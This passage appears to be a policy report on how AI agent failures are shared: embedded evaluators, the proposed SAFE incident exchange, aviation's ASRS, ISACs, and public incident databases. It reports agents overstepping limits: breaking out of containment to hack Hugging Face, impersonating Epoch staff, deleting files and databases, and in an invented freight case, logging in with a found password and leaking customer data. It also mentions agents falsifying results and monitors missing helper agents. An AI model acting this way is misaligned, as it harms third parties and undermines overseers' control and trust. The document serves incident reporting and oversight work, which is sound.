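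Now suppose the evaluator finds the same gap at firm B. It then knows that the fault isn't unique to one company, which neither company knows. With permission from both, it could publish a short warning that monitors at two developers ignored helper agents. If either refused, it could still tell each firm about its own gap, but other agent developers would have to discover the problem themselves.

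In this example, an exclusivity rule banning simultaneous work wouldn't affect the job at firm B if the work at firm A had ended. If the work at firm A was to last four months, like Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, an organisation-wide ban could delay the question to firm B by up to three months. A six-month cooling-off period for the whole organisation would delay it further, until long after firm A had repaired its own monitor.

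### What a leak would cost, and what silence would

The fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator that studies training may see methods that a developer spent a lot of money on, and a rival could copy some of them from a few sentences of description. Reuters quotes a person with knowledge of past dealings who says that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. Embedded assessments are so new that there is little evidence about how often they lead to leaks or how much comparing firms helps.

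The information that would help a rival compete is mostly different from what would help it avoid a failure. The two overlap most when training caused the failure, for example when a reward encouraged agents to falsify their results. So it would make sense for restrictions on evaluators to depend on what each person has seen. Someone who has read a developer's training records could wait several months before working at a rival, while someone who has only attacked its monitors could start much sooner. Having the developer's staff watch evaluators all day seems likely to do more harm than good, because employees who know about a mishandled incident would be less likely to mention it with a colleague in the room.

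METR's confidentiality levels can stop its staff from telling each other what they saw. Its teams at Anthropic and OpenAI would then learn no more from each other than two separate organisations would. One senior person, embedded at neither company, could read both teams' findings and maintain the list of questions. That person would know a lot, but it is much easier to vet one person and agree a long cooling-off period for them than to do so for everyone.

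Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, could reduce the risk further. MINT Research describes an argument by Carly Tryens of AVERI for using them as a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing". An evaluator could run the same test in an enclave at each of two developers and take away only the results, such as how many of 100 forbidden actions each developer's monitor caught. This works well for failures the evaluator already knows how to test for, but it helps less with new ones, which somebody usually has to notice first by reading the records.

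## Confidential incident exchanges between firms

An evaluator can pass lessons only between the few companies that give it access, while an incident exchange could cover hundreds of firms, including deployers that no evaluator works with. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition Nvidia had launched eight days earlier, proposed an incident exchange for AI agents called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

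The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) supports confidential incident exchanges because firms usually investigate AI security incidents internally and keep what they learn to themselves. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft and published it as a request for comments, so any of its terms could still change.

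### What members would report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report: an AI system accessing or exploiting another organisation's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live system after its operator suspects it lacks permission. The last trigger depends on what people do as well as what the agent does, so it gives operators a good reason to stop an agent at the first suspicion, but also a reason not to write their suspicions down.

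The draft says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that an agent's belief that it was in a simulation doesn't excuse a firm from reporting. Tests like Anthropic's, in which a configuration error left models connected to the internet, would therefore be reportable. The rule also saves time, because a firm can report an event without first working out what its agent believed.

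Members would report certain near misses too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and lists several uses for reports, including preventing repeats, finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. An exchange should be good at preventing repeats and finding new risks, but it would be much worse at estimating risk, because the number of reports depends on how willing firms are to send them.

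The list of reportable events comes from security specialists and misses some agent failures. Claude's visa applications went through a form that anyone could use, so the model arguably neither broke into a system nor leaked anything. The Replit agent that deleted a database already had access to it. SAFE might accept cases like these as near misses, but adding a trigger for any serious action outside the agent's task would be safer.

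### The evidence they would keep

After an incident, members would preserve a detailed record. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, traces, tool calls, logs, configurations, the versions of the model and its safeguards, the agent's credentials, any human approvals, and a complete timeline. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar record. The approvals are particularly useful because they show whether a person agreed to the step that went wrong.

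Many deployers couldn't supply all of this, because most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied don't give users a detailed trace. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* (2026) warns that an event without the listed evidence becomes "institutionally invisible". That seems a real danger if SAFE requires the listed evidence before it accepts a report, because a small firm with an incomplete trace may still have noticed something that others need to know.

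Firms can keep good records at a large scale. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Uber has given the alliance a system that reconstructs the full chain of causes behind an agent's actions, and runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

### An invented incident on SAFE's timeline

Suppose a freight company's agent has to book a delivery slot at another firm's warehouse. The booking page rejects the request. The agent finds a warehouse employee's password in an old email, logs in to the warehouse's scheduling system and books the slot. It also uploads a spreadsheet with the addresses of 300 of the freight company's customers. Someone at the freight company notices on Monday morning.

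| Deadline in the draft | What is due | What the freight company does |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notice to the affected organisation | Switches off the agent and phones the warehouse, which cancels the password |
| 72 hours (Thursday) | Notice to customers, if exposure of their data is credible | Writes to the 300 customers |
| Four business days (Friday) | Initial confidential report to SAFE | Describes what the agent did, without yet knowing why |
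| 30 days | Public preliminary report, where security, legal and investigative limits allow | Publishes the basic facts and leaves out the warehouse's name |
| 90 days | Update on remedies | Confirms that the agent can't read old email and that a person approves any new login |

Friday's report could help other firms soonest. If SAFE already held two reports of agents using passwords found in email, it could warn its members the following week, long before anyone explained this agent's behaviour.

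The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines produce unreliable reports when they assume a finished root-cause analysis. SAFE mostly avoids this by asking for an initial report, then a factual one, and only later an account of remedies. Thirty days is still tight for anything beyond the basic facts, given that OpenAI took just over five weeks to publish its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. The deadlines also don't help until somebody notices the incident, which was often the slowest step in the 2026 cases.

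### From reports to guidance

For each incident, SAFE would review the model and its safeguards, the tools, the software environment, the monitoring, the people in charge and the suppliers. For the freight company, reviewers might ask why the agent could read old email, whether the monitor detected the login, and why a password alone was enough to log in. Under the draft, they would also ask whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tooling partner undermined a control the firm relied on. That question would suit cases like Irregular's, where one evaluator's test led to an incident involving several customers.

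When a weakness keeps appearing, SAFE would publish ways to address it. The draft gives examples for agents that reach real systems by mistake. Firms could block outgoing connections by default and list the targets an agent may contact. An independent party could check that a test environment is isolated. Software could monitor the agent's actions in real time and stop it automatically whenever it is unclear what the agent is permitted to do.

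Some of this guidance would be machine-readable, such as detection rules, policies and reusable tests. After the freight incident, SAFE could publish a rule that flags any login with an account the firm didn't issue to the agent. It could also publish a test that places a decoy password in a mock mailbox and counts how often an agent tries it. These would be more useful than a written warning because another firm could find out in an afternoon whether its own agent has the problem, without needing to know whose agent failed first.

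Somebody has to make sure that the rules and tests work, because signing the code can prove who wrote a detection rule but not that the rule catches anything. SiliconANGLE quotes Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC, who called the alliance's whole model "a little bit fraught" because open-source projects accept contributions from many people and rely heavily on volunteers.

### Governance, and who has joined

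The draft invites model developers, firms that use agents, cloud and tool providers, evaluators, independent researchers, critical infrastructure operators and standards bodies to take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". No single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings, and the same rules would apply to open and proprietary systems.

On 2 September, Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. This was sensible because Nvidia sells chips to many of the firms that would submit reports, and few of them would want to describe their failures to an important supplier.

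The alliance grew from about two dozen founding members to more than 120 in its first week or so. Its members include Microsoft, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral, and large software users such as Visa, BlackRock and Capital One. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members in August. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were still absent in September.

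The exchange was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as the current request for comments. By early December 2026, the alliance had not announced a launch, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced that it was joining. This is a serious gap because those two companies' agents were behind the best-documented break-ins of 2026. In August, Cybersecurity Dive had doubted that the guidelines would gain much traction without them.

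Their absence doesn't show that they object to sharing. When the alliance launched, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had stayed out because it was concerned that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could be weaponised. That is an objection to the alliance's wider support for open models and has little to do with reporting incidents. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all back Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, which coordinates fixes for vulnerable open-source software. So letting firms join SAFE without joining the alliance might help.

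The three companies may prefer institutions of their own. They hope to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could require members to exchange incident reports, but it wouldn't necessarily include the deployers that make up much of SAFE's intended membership.

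### NASA's reporting system for aviation

SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The history of ASRS begins with a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

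The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA had the expertise to understand them and no power to punish anyone.

CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay by a pilot who once used the system, describes the kind of event the system handles. The pilot briefly flew through a corner of the restricted airspace around a busy airport. A controller had said to "remain clear", but another radio call blocked part of the message and the pilot understood "you are cleared". Nothing happened as a result, but any pilot could mishear the instruction the same way, and only someone who reads reports from many cockpits can see the pattern.

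The report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keep no copy. They also remove other identifying details before the report goes into the database. Reporters don't have to rely only on NASA's promise of confidentiality, because NASA no longer has their names to reveal.

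The FAA waives the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days. Accidents, criminal offences and repeat offenders don't qualify. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may still record it, but the pilot can show the returned strip to avoid the fine or suspension. Even this limited protection makes reporting the safer choice for someone who has made an honest mistake and doesn't know whether a controller noticed.

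TinyFish, which builds web agents, says NASA has received more than a million reports over several decades without once exposing a reporter's identity. *SAFE Explained*, an introduction to the proposal by the security company Mitiga, gives a total of about two million. NASA uses the reports to alert the FAA and others who can fix a hazard, and it publishes a newsletter and a searchable database of de-identified reports.

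These numbers are excellent evidence that people trust the system. They are much weaker evidence of how many accidents it has prevented, because better aircraft, better training and many other changes also made flying safer over the same decades. Since reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one airport may mean only that its pilots have become more conscientious about filing them.

### What SAFE lacks, and what follows for candour

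TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* objects that SAFE has copied aviation's reporting without the protections that make people willing to report. SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, no waiver of penalties and no legal safe harbour. Under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a firm that preserves its agent's trace may be preserving evidence that can be used to sue it.

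After TinyFish made this criticism, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which partly addresses the point about an independent home. But a foundation that depends on industry members is still less independent than NASA. To increase its independence, SAFE could give the raw reports to a small staff who work for none of the members, and let the members see only the de-identified results.

The draft includes de-identification as a principle, but it will be hard to put into practice. NASA can discard its record of who sent a report once its analysts have asked their questions. SAFE has to keep the firm's identity on record for at least three months, because it expects a public report from the firm after 30 days and an update on remedies after 90. A developer's report may also identify its sender through the model or test it describes, whereas a report of a misheard radio call could come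 from almost any pilot.

ASRS also takes reports from individuals, while SAFE would mostly take them from organisations. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, but an engineer who sees an agent probing a network would have to persuade managers, and probably lawyers, before the company sent SAFE anything. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, staff noticed warning signs that the people in charge didn't understand, and a report that needed those people's approval might never have been sent.

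The alliance expects firms to take part anyway because cybersecurity has a culture of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a vice president and deputy security chief at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people "want to share". The alliance's rapid growth partly supports this expectation. But companies that share threat intelligence usually describe what an attacker did to them. That is much easier than admitting what their own agent did to somebody else, which a SAFE report would often require.

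The lack of protection probably matters less for break-ins than it first appears. The freight company has to tell the warehouse what happened whether or not it reports to SAFE, and most of its legal exposure comes from the incident and from telling the warehouse. A confidential report a few days later adds some risk, but not much.

Firms have less reason to report near misses. If the warehouse had required a second code and the agent's login had failed, perhaps nobody outside the freight company would have known. Reporting it would then create a risk where there had been none, and the benefit would go mainly to other firms. So without protection, SAFE would probably receive reports of incidents that were going to come out anyway and miss many of the early warnings from near misses that make ASRS valuable.

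One remedy would be to handle serious incidents and near misses separately. Serious incidents could follow the draft's timeline, with named firms and public reports. Near misses could go through a channel much closer to NASA's, open to individual employees and with no public report or 90-day update. The exchange could then delete the sender's identity as soon as its analysts had finished their questions. Only a government can waive its own penalties, but the exchange could adopt the other features of NASA's system itself.

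Aviation also separates accident investigation from near-miss reporting. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the harness, the software that runs an agent, resembles an aircraft's flight recorder, and that security experts could choose better controls if they could read it after an accident. The comparison suits the trace, but flight recorders are used mainly to investigate accidents, which in the United States is the job of the National Transportation Safety Board. ASRS relies on written accounts from the people involved and doesn't handle accidents. Under SAFE's draft, one organisation would do both, and firms may report fewer near misses to a body that would also investigate those firms after a disaster.

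### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, which include leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety-relevant information. The exchange has begun as a pilot among the six members, with legal and technical arrangements that protect intellectual property and keep the companies within competition law.

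The agreement covers only a few kinds of information. Members can share vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model. They can also share evidence of capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, hacking or autonomous action.

Some agent failures fit these categories better than others. A hidden instruction that makes an office agent leak files is clearly a vulnerability. An agent that escapes a sandbox unprompted could count as a flaw or as a worrying capability. A coding agent that deletes the wrong database because it misread its instructions might qualify as a flaw in "intended functionality", but the Forum's examples mostly involve attackers, so an engineer deciding what to share could reasonably leave it out.

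Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. These include improving threat detection, designing evaluations, planning incident responses, strengthening safeguards and repairing weaknesses in their own systems. A member could, for instance, generate synthetic training data to close a known safety gap, but couldn't use a rival's report to make its product faster. This restriction should make members more candid, because they have less reason to fear that describing a failure will help a competitor.

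The Forum reports that the first year of the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and helped produce resources for dealing with misuse. Its May 2026 brief gives no examples of these improvements and no count of reports, so outsiders can't judge how well the exchange works. Some secrecy is inevitable, but the Forum could publish how many warnings its members sent and how many led to a change without revealing anything about a model.

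It plans to admit other frontier developers, explore sharing with governments and distribute safety tools more widely. Until then, deployers benefit mainly when a member fixes a model they rent. They wouldn't learn that their own permissions were too broad, because that fault is their own.

### Sector exchanges in cybersecurity

The established exchanges in cybersecurity are Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs. They grew out of a 1998 US presidential directive that encouraged operators of critical infrastructure to pool information about attacks. Each serves one sector, such as finance, health care, electricity or car-making, and most are member-funded nonprofits.

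Suppose a bank discovers a fraudulent email that installs malicious software. It sends the finance ISAC the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the file and the address of the server the software contacts. Analysts check the details and pass them on without the bank's name, and other banks load them into their filters. This can happen within hours, and the recipients don't need to know why the first bank fell for the email.

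Members use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol to control who can see a warning. Red restricts it to the people who receive it, amber to those who need it in the recipient's organisation and its clients, and green to the wider community. Clear means anyone can see it. Agent incident reports could use the same labels now. The freight company might mark its trace red, its description of the cause amber and the advice about old passwords clear.

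An ISAC can also rely on internal separation instead of an independent custodian. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation runs the electricity ISAC and also enforces reliability standards on power companies, so it keeps the ISAC's staff and information separate from its enforcement work. Members must trust this internal barrier, which is less reassuring than sending reports to NASA, but the example shows that an industry will sometimes accept one.

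The method works best when there is an attacker. If a web page carries hidden instructions for agents, other firms can block its address. There is nothing similar to block when an agent uses the wrong password while trying to complete its task, and other firms need to learn from how the agent was set up. ISACs could handle the first kind of case now with few changes. For the second kind, they would need the sort of review that SAFE proposes.

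The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The centre could pass warnings between sectors, such as from a hospital to a bank that uses the same agent. But the plan describes the centre's role as sharing information about security threats, so it might not cover failures that involve no attacker.

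### The exchanges compared

| | SAFE (proposed) | NASA's ASRS | Frontier Model Forum | ISACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers, deployers, suppliers, evaluators and researchers | Individual pilots, controllers and other aviation staff | Six large developers | Firms in one sector |
| Who holds the reports | The exchange, under planned neutral governance | NASA, which is separate from the regulator | An industry body and its members | Usually a nonprofit that members fund |
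| Protection | De-identification planned; no safe harbour | NASA removes identities; the FAA waives some penalties | Limits on use; safeguards for intellectual property | Sharing labels and removal of names; a 2015 US law aimed to protect the sharing of threat data |
| Output | Public guidance, tests and detection rules | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database | Private warnings and some resources on misuse | Alerts and technical data, mostly for members |

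Each exchange would share the freight incident differently. The Forum would learn of it only if the model's developer heard about it and thought it worth sharing. A transport ISAC could warn other hauliers within days, but a hospital whose agent also reads old email would probably hear nothing. Under a system like NASA's, the employee who noticed the login could report the incident on their own. Only SAFE is designed to reach both the hospital and the developer, and it isn't operating yet.

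Amazon and Microsoft have taken part in both the alliance and the Forum's agreement, so they seem well placed to pass information between deployers and developers. They could share what they learn from SAFE's public guidance with the Forum. Sharing in the other direction is harder because none of the Forum's nine permitted uses obviously covers passing a rival's warning to another exchange. Adding a tenth use, for general lessons that identify neither the firm nor the model, would let a warning from OpenAI or Anthropic reach SAFE's members even if neither company joins SAFE.

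## Public incident databases

Public incident databases are open to anyone because they collect failures that are already public. METR gathered its 44 incidents from several developers, whereas these databases depend on news stories, court filings, research and companies' own statements. Editors compile the AI Incident Database by hand. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically compiles incidents from the news. Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry, a newer catalogue, concentrates on agents.

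### How a news story becomes a record

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. According to McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, where "report" means a source document such as an article or a company's statement. The submitter enters the document's web address, title, author, dates and full text. An editor then applies five tests from the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The tests require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the same harm would probably have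 happened without the AI.

The editor also checks whether the event already has a record. If it does, the editor adds the new source, such as a second article or a later lawsuit, to that record. Otherwise, the editor creates a numbered record with a cautious title, a description of about 500 characters, a date, and tags for the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. The editor records what sources allege and doesn't judge whether the allegations are true.

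McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, described a growing backlog of submissions that didn't qualify as incidents but still showed where AI could do harm, and proposed a separate category for them, called "issues". They also introduced "variants", which are new events that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. Variants don't need to have been reported elsewhere first, so a firm whose coding agent deletes its files could add its case to an existing record without any press coverage.

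The inclusion criteria are reasonable for a history of harm, but they still exclude many of the early warnings that would be most useful to an exchange between firms. A near miss counts only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A bank clerk who stops a transfer to a scammer meets that condition, but a retailer's own filter that stops its agent from emailing out customers' data usually wouldn't. Errors confined to testing don't normally count either.

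By January 2026 the AI Incident Database had gathered more than 5,000 reports. In mid-November the newest record on its home page was number 1828, about the agents that impersonated Epoch AI staff and probed its website. The record is based on Epoch's own account. Epoch didn't name the models because it hadn't verified which ones were involved, so readers can't check whether they use the same ones.

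Agents account for a small part of the AI Incident Database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, put 11 of the 148 records added from May to July in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and 27 in a group for scams and impersonation. Later additions include reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent deleted most of the files in a start-up founder's home directory, and that a Claude Code agent deleted about 48,000 live project files and their version history.

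The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face break-in as *Incident 1604*. In the autumn of 2026 the record linked 12 reports, including Hugging Face's disclosure, two statements from OpenAI and a technical reconstruction by outside researchers. The editor added a dated timeline and explained that the incident date, 11 July, is an inference. The record is a very good starting point for learning what happened. But the 12 reports do not include METR and Redwood's investigation, and the description mentions test solutions but not the automated scorer that preoccupied the agents. A developer that read only this description would miss the best evidence about why the agents attacked.

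### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's monitor sorts and summarises cases automatically, without an editor for each one. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger one classifies each remaining group as an incident, a hazard or an unrelated event. It then classifies each article separately, and the group takes the most common label. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the title and summary and add details such as the country and the type of harm.

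To link duplicates, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to a new one, and a language model checks whether any of them describes the same event. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days. The OECD warns that the monitor is likely to treat later articles about the same event as a separate event.

This method produces far more entries than editors could. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards around 10 November 2026 and about 19,027 three days later, an increase of roughly 30 a day. Many have little to do with failures. The entries for 9 and 10 November include a forecast that AI will cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. Another entry from those days, about Claude accidentally deleting a law professor's lecture notes, is much closer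 to what a firm running agents would look for.

The Hugging Face break-in has at least three entries in the monitor. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July, doesn't mention OpenAI, which had not yet said its agents were responsible. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (OECD, 2026), dated 25 July, names OpenAI and dates the attack correctly. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (OECD, 2026), dated 26 July, puts the attack on 22 July, more than a week late. Someone counting entries would count this break-in three times. The monitor is useful for finding cases to read about elsewhere, but its totals measure news coverage more than failures.

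Automated classification can also build on human editing. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system in which language models classify the AI Incident Database's reports under five schemes. It also describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. This division of labour seems better because people have already decided which reports concern the same event.

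### The founder's account of why companies stay away

McGregor expected companies and governments to run their own databases and share the contents. McGregor writes that, eight years later, this has not happened as the founders hoped, although companies have the engineers and records to explain their failures.

McGregor thinks the main obstacle is that an incident database documents harm, which people suing for damages have to establish. A court can also order a company to hand over its internal records, including its own account of what went wrong. McGregor thinks this legal risk is growing because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the result.

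Companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws. These serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as harm. McGregor advises companies to also collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This would make each company's products safer, but it would help other firms only if the requirements were shared. Companies could share them fairly safely, because a requirement such as "Agents must not be able to delete backups" is useful to anyone and doesn't reveal whether the company that wrote it ever lost a backup.

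Not everyone agrees that reporting adds to legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database, argues that a company that learned from reported incidents could use the record of them to show it had acted reasonably. The same record could hurt a company that reported a fault and didn't fix it.

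McGregor's explanation fits what companies did in 2026. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Epoch all published accounts that entered the database, but each concerned an event that at least one other organisation already knew about. As with SAFE, most of the missing reports probably concern failures known only to the organisation where they happened. Liability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since companies also have commercial reasons to stay silent.

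### The Agent Incident Registry

General databases rarely record the details that matter most for agents, such as how a failure began and how much the agent could do without approval. Kumar and colleagues built their registry to record these details, and it covers events disclosed from 2022 to 5 September 2026.

An event needs at least one web page that the curators could retrieve, and an exact quotation from it that establishes the event or the demonstrated weakness, to enter the registry. The curators preferred pages from the vendor, the researcher, a court or a regulator. For 30 of the 487 records, the original was unavailable, so they accepted a secondary report and marked the record as medium confidence. They set aside another 52 leads that had no retrievable support and excluded them from every statistic. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves only that a source made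 a claim, but it lets readers check the claim quickly.

The team searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates. They compared identifiers, quotations, dates and titles to find duplicates, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging removed 115 candidates. A second person then checked all the records but could see the first person's labels, so the check is little evidence of whether two people working independently would agree.

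The registry's main population is the 336 records in which the system was generative AI and the agent itself acted. It excludes cases such as an attacker stealing data from an AI system or a person acting on its bad advice. Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved real harm to somebody. This does not mean that about a quarter of agent failures do harm, as the full catalogue shows.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
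|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| An AI system failed with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Someone disclosed a weakness in a product responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated a weakness | 86 | 3 |

People who look for weaknesses usually report them before anyone is harmed, while failures in ordinary use tend to become public because they harmed someone. The share of records involving real harm therefore depends mostly on how many of each kind the curators found. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 main records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding those 75 raises the share from 24% to 31%.

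The same problem affects the registry's figures on autonomy and harm. In the main population, real harm appears in 8% of records about assistants that mostly respond to a user and in 54% of records about fully autonomous agents. Most of this apparent gap comes from how the cases reached the public. Disclosures and demonstrations account for 76 of the 83 assistant records, compared with 26 of the 59 records about autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, which come from real attacks and safety failures, harm occurred in six of seven for assistants (86%) and 30 of 33 for autonomous agents (91%). Seven assistant records are too few to prove that autonomy makes no difference.

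Kumar and colleagues also used the registry to check InjecAgent, the set of security tests in which an attacker triggers every failure. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases pair each of 17 user tools with each of 62 attacks. The cases covered only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Matching them took some judgement, because InjecAgent runs every case in the same generic software. InjecAgent was also designed to test hidden instructions, so omitting other failures is not a fault. The comparison is still a useful warning to a firm that treats a good score on one benchmark as evidence that its agent is safe. In 77 of the registry's records, an agent did real harm with no attacker involved, for instance by running destructive commands or publishing something without being asked.

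Kumar and colleagues declare that their employer sells agent-security products, and that this conflict of interest bears on how they collected and labelled the records. Such a company benefits if agents look dangerous and existing tests look inadequate, and readers could easily get both impressions from the registry. The safeguards against this are the quotations, the published rules and the researchers' repeated warnings against reading the totals as risk. They plan a correction process independent of their employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the data. Outsiders can't easily check how the researchers chose which records to include, so that choice deserves less trust than the individual records.

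Public sources also leave large gaps that no curator can fill. For 390 of the 487 records, they don't show whether a safeguard worked. The registry has a field for the access the agent's tools had, but the entry is "unknown" in every record. A firm would need that information to decide whether its own agent could fail the same way.

### Why the counts mislead

The effect of selective disclosure is easy to underestimate. Suppose agents cause 1,000 type A failures and 100 type B failures in a year. In type A, an agent deletes a file and an employee restores it without reporting the failure. In type B, a hidden instruction makes an agent leak data, and security researchers, who tend to publish such cases, find out.

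| | Actual failures | Share disclosed | Records in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Type B | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Suppose organisations disclose 1% of type A failures and 50% of type B failures. If 10,000 failures of type A and 1,000 of type B occur, the database will contain 100 records of type A and 500 of type B. Type B will look five times as common as type A, although it is a tenth as common. The database exaggerates type B's relative frequency by a factor of 50, the ratio between the two disclosure rates. Adding more years of data wouldn't help, because the same disclosure rates would produce the same distortion.

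The counts can't be corrected for unreported failures because nobody knows the disclosure rates, and when a rate is low, a small error in it changes the estimate a lot. Ten records of type A would represent 1,000 failures at a disclosure rate of 1%, but 2,000 at 0.5% and 500 at 2%. Ecologists' method of estimating hidden populations from the overlap between separate samples doesn't work here either. Kumar and colleagues point out that their sources overlap and are not random samples, so the duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed.

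Trends are just as unreliable. If publicity about one accident persuaded firms to disclose 3% of type A failures instead of 1%, the database would show 30 cases instead of ten, and agents would seem to have become three times as dangerous. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that AI incidents appeared to be surging, citing a rise of almost 50% in the OECD's count between April and October. According to the OECD monitor's own page in November 2026, incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news. Editors' interests can also produce clusters of cases. Atherton explains that a group of cases from Kosovo partly reflects a deliberate search of the local press, and warns against reading it as a measure of how often harm occurred.

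Ranking firms by how many records they have in a database could be harmful. Suppose one firm has 200 failures and publishes 10% of them, while another has 1,000 and publishes 1%. The database would hold 20 records for the first firm and 10 for the second. A customer who chose the firm with fewer records would pick the one with five times as many failures, and both firms would learn to publish less.

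Even a complete count of failures wouldn't show which firm was safer without the number of tasks each had run. If one firm had 200 failures in a million agent tasks and another had 1,000 in ten million, their failure rates would be two and one per 10,000 tasks, so the firm with more failures would be safer. Such comparisons are possible in aviation because, as McGregor told Bloomberg Government, the government collects data on accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. No public AI database records how many tasks agents perform.

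### What firms can use the records for

A single well-documented record can show that a failure is possible, even if the collection is unrepresentative, so the databases are good sources of new tests. A firm that reads about the Claude Code agent and the 48,000 files could give its own coding agent a broken copy of a project to repair, count how often it deletes files it wasn't asked to touch, and check whether it can reach the backups. The test would cost little and would give the firm information about its own agent that it can't get from any database.

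The registry's categories can also serve as a checklist. A firm could sort its existing tests by kind of system and by how the failure starts, then look for combinations it has not tested. If every test begins with an attacker's message, the firm could add some in which a tool stops responding, the agent has more access than it needs, or an earlier step has left a database half-changed. A combination with no incidents in the registry is harder to interpret, because the failure may be rare or the firms that have seen it may not have reported it.

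## Mandatory reports to governments

Public databases hold only the failures that somebody chose to disclose or couldn't hide, but a law can require a company to report a failure that no outsider knows about. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws for developers of the most powerful models, and in October 2026 the US federal government began building its own reporting process. These reports are mainly meant for officials, so other firms benefit only if the officials share information from them.

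### What the laws require

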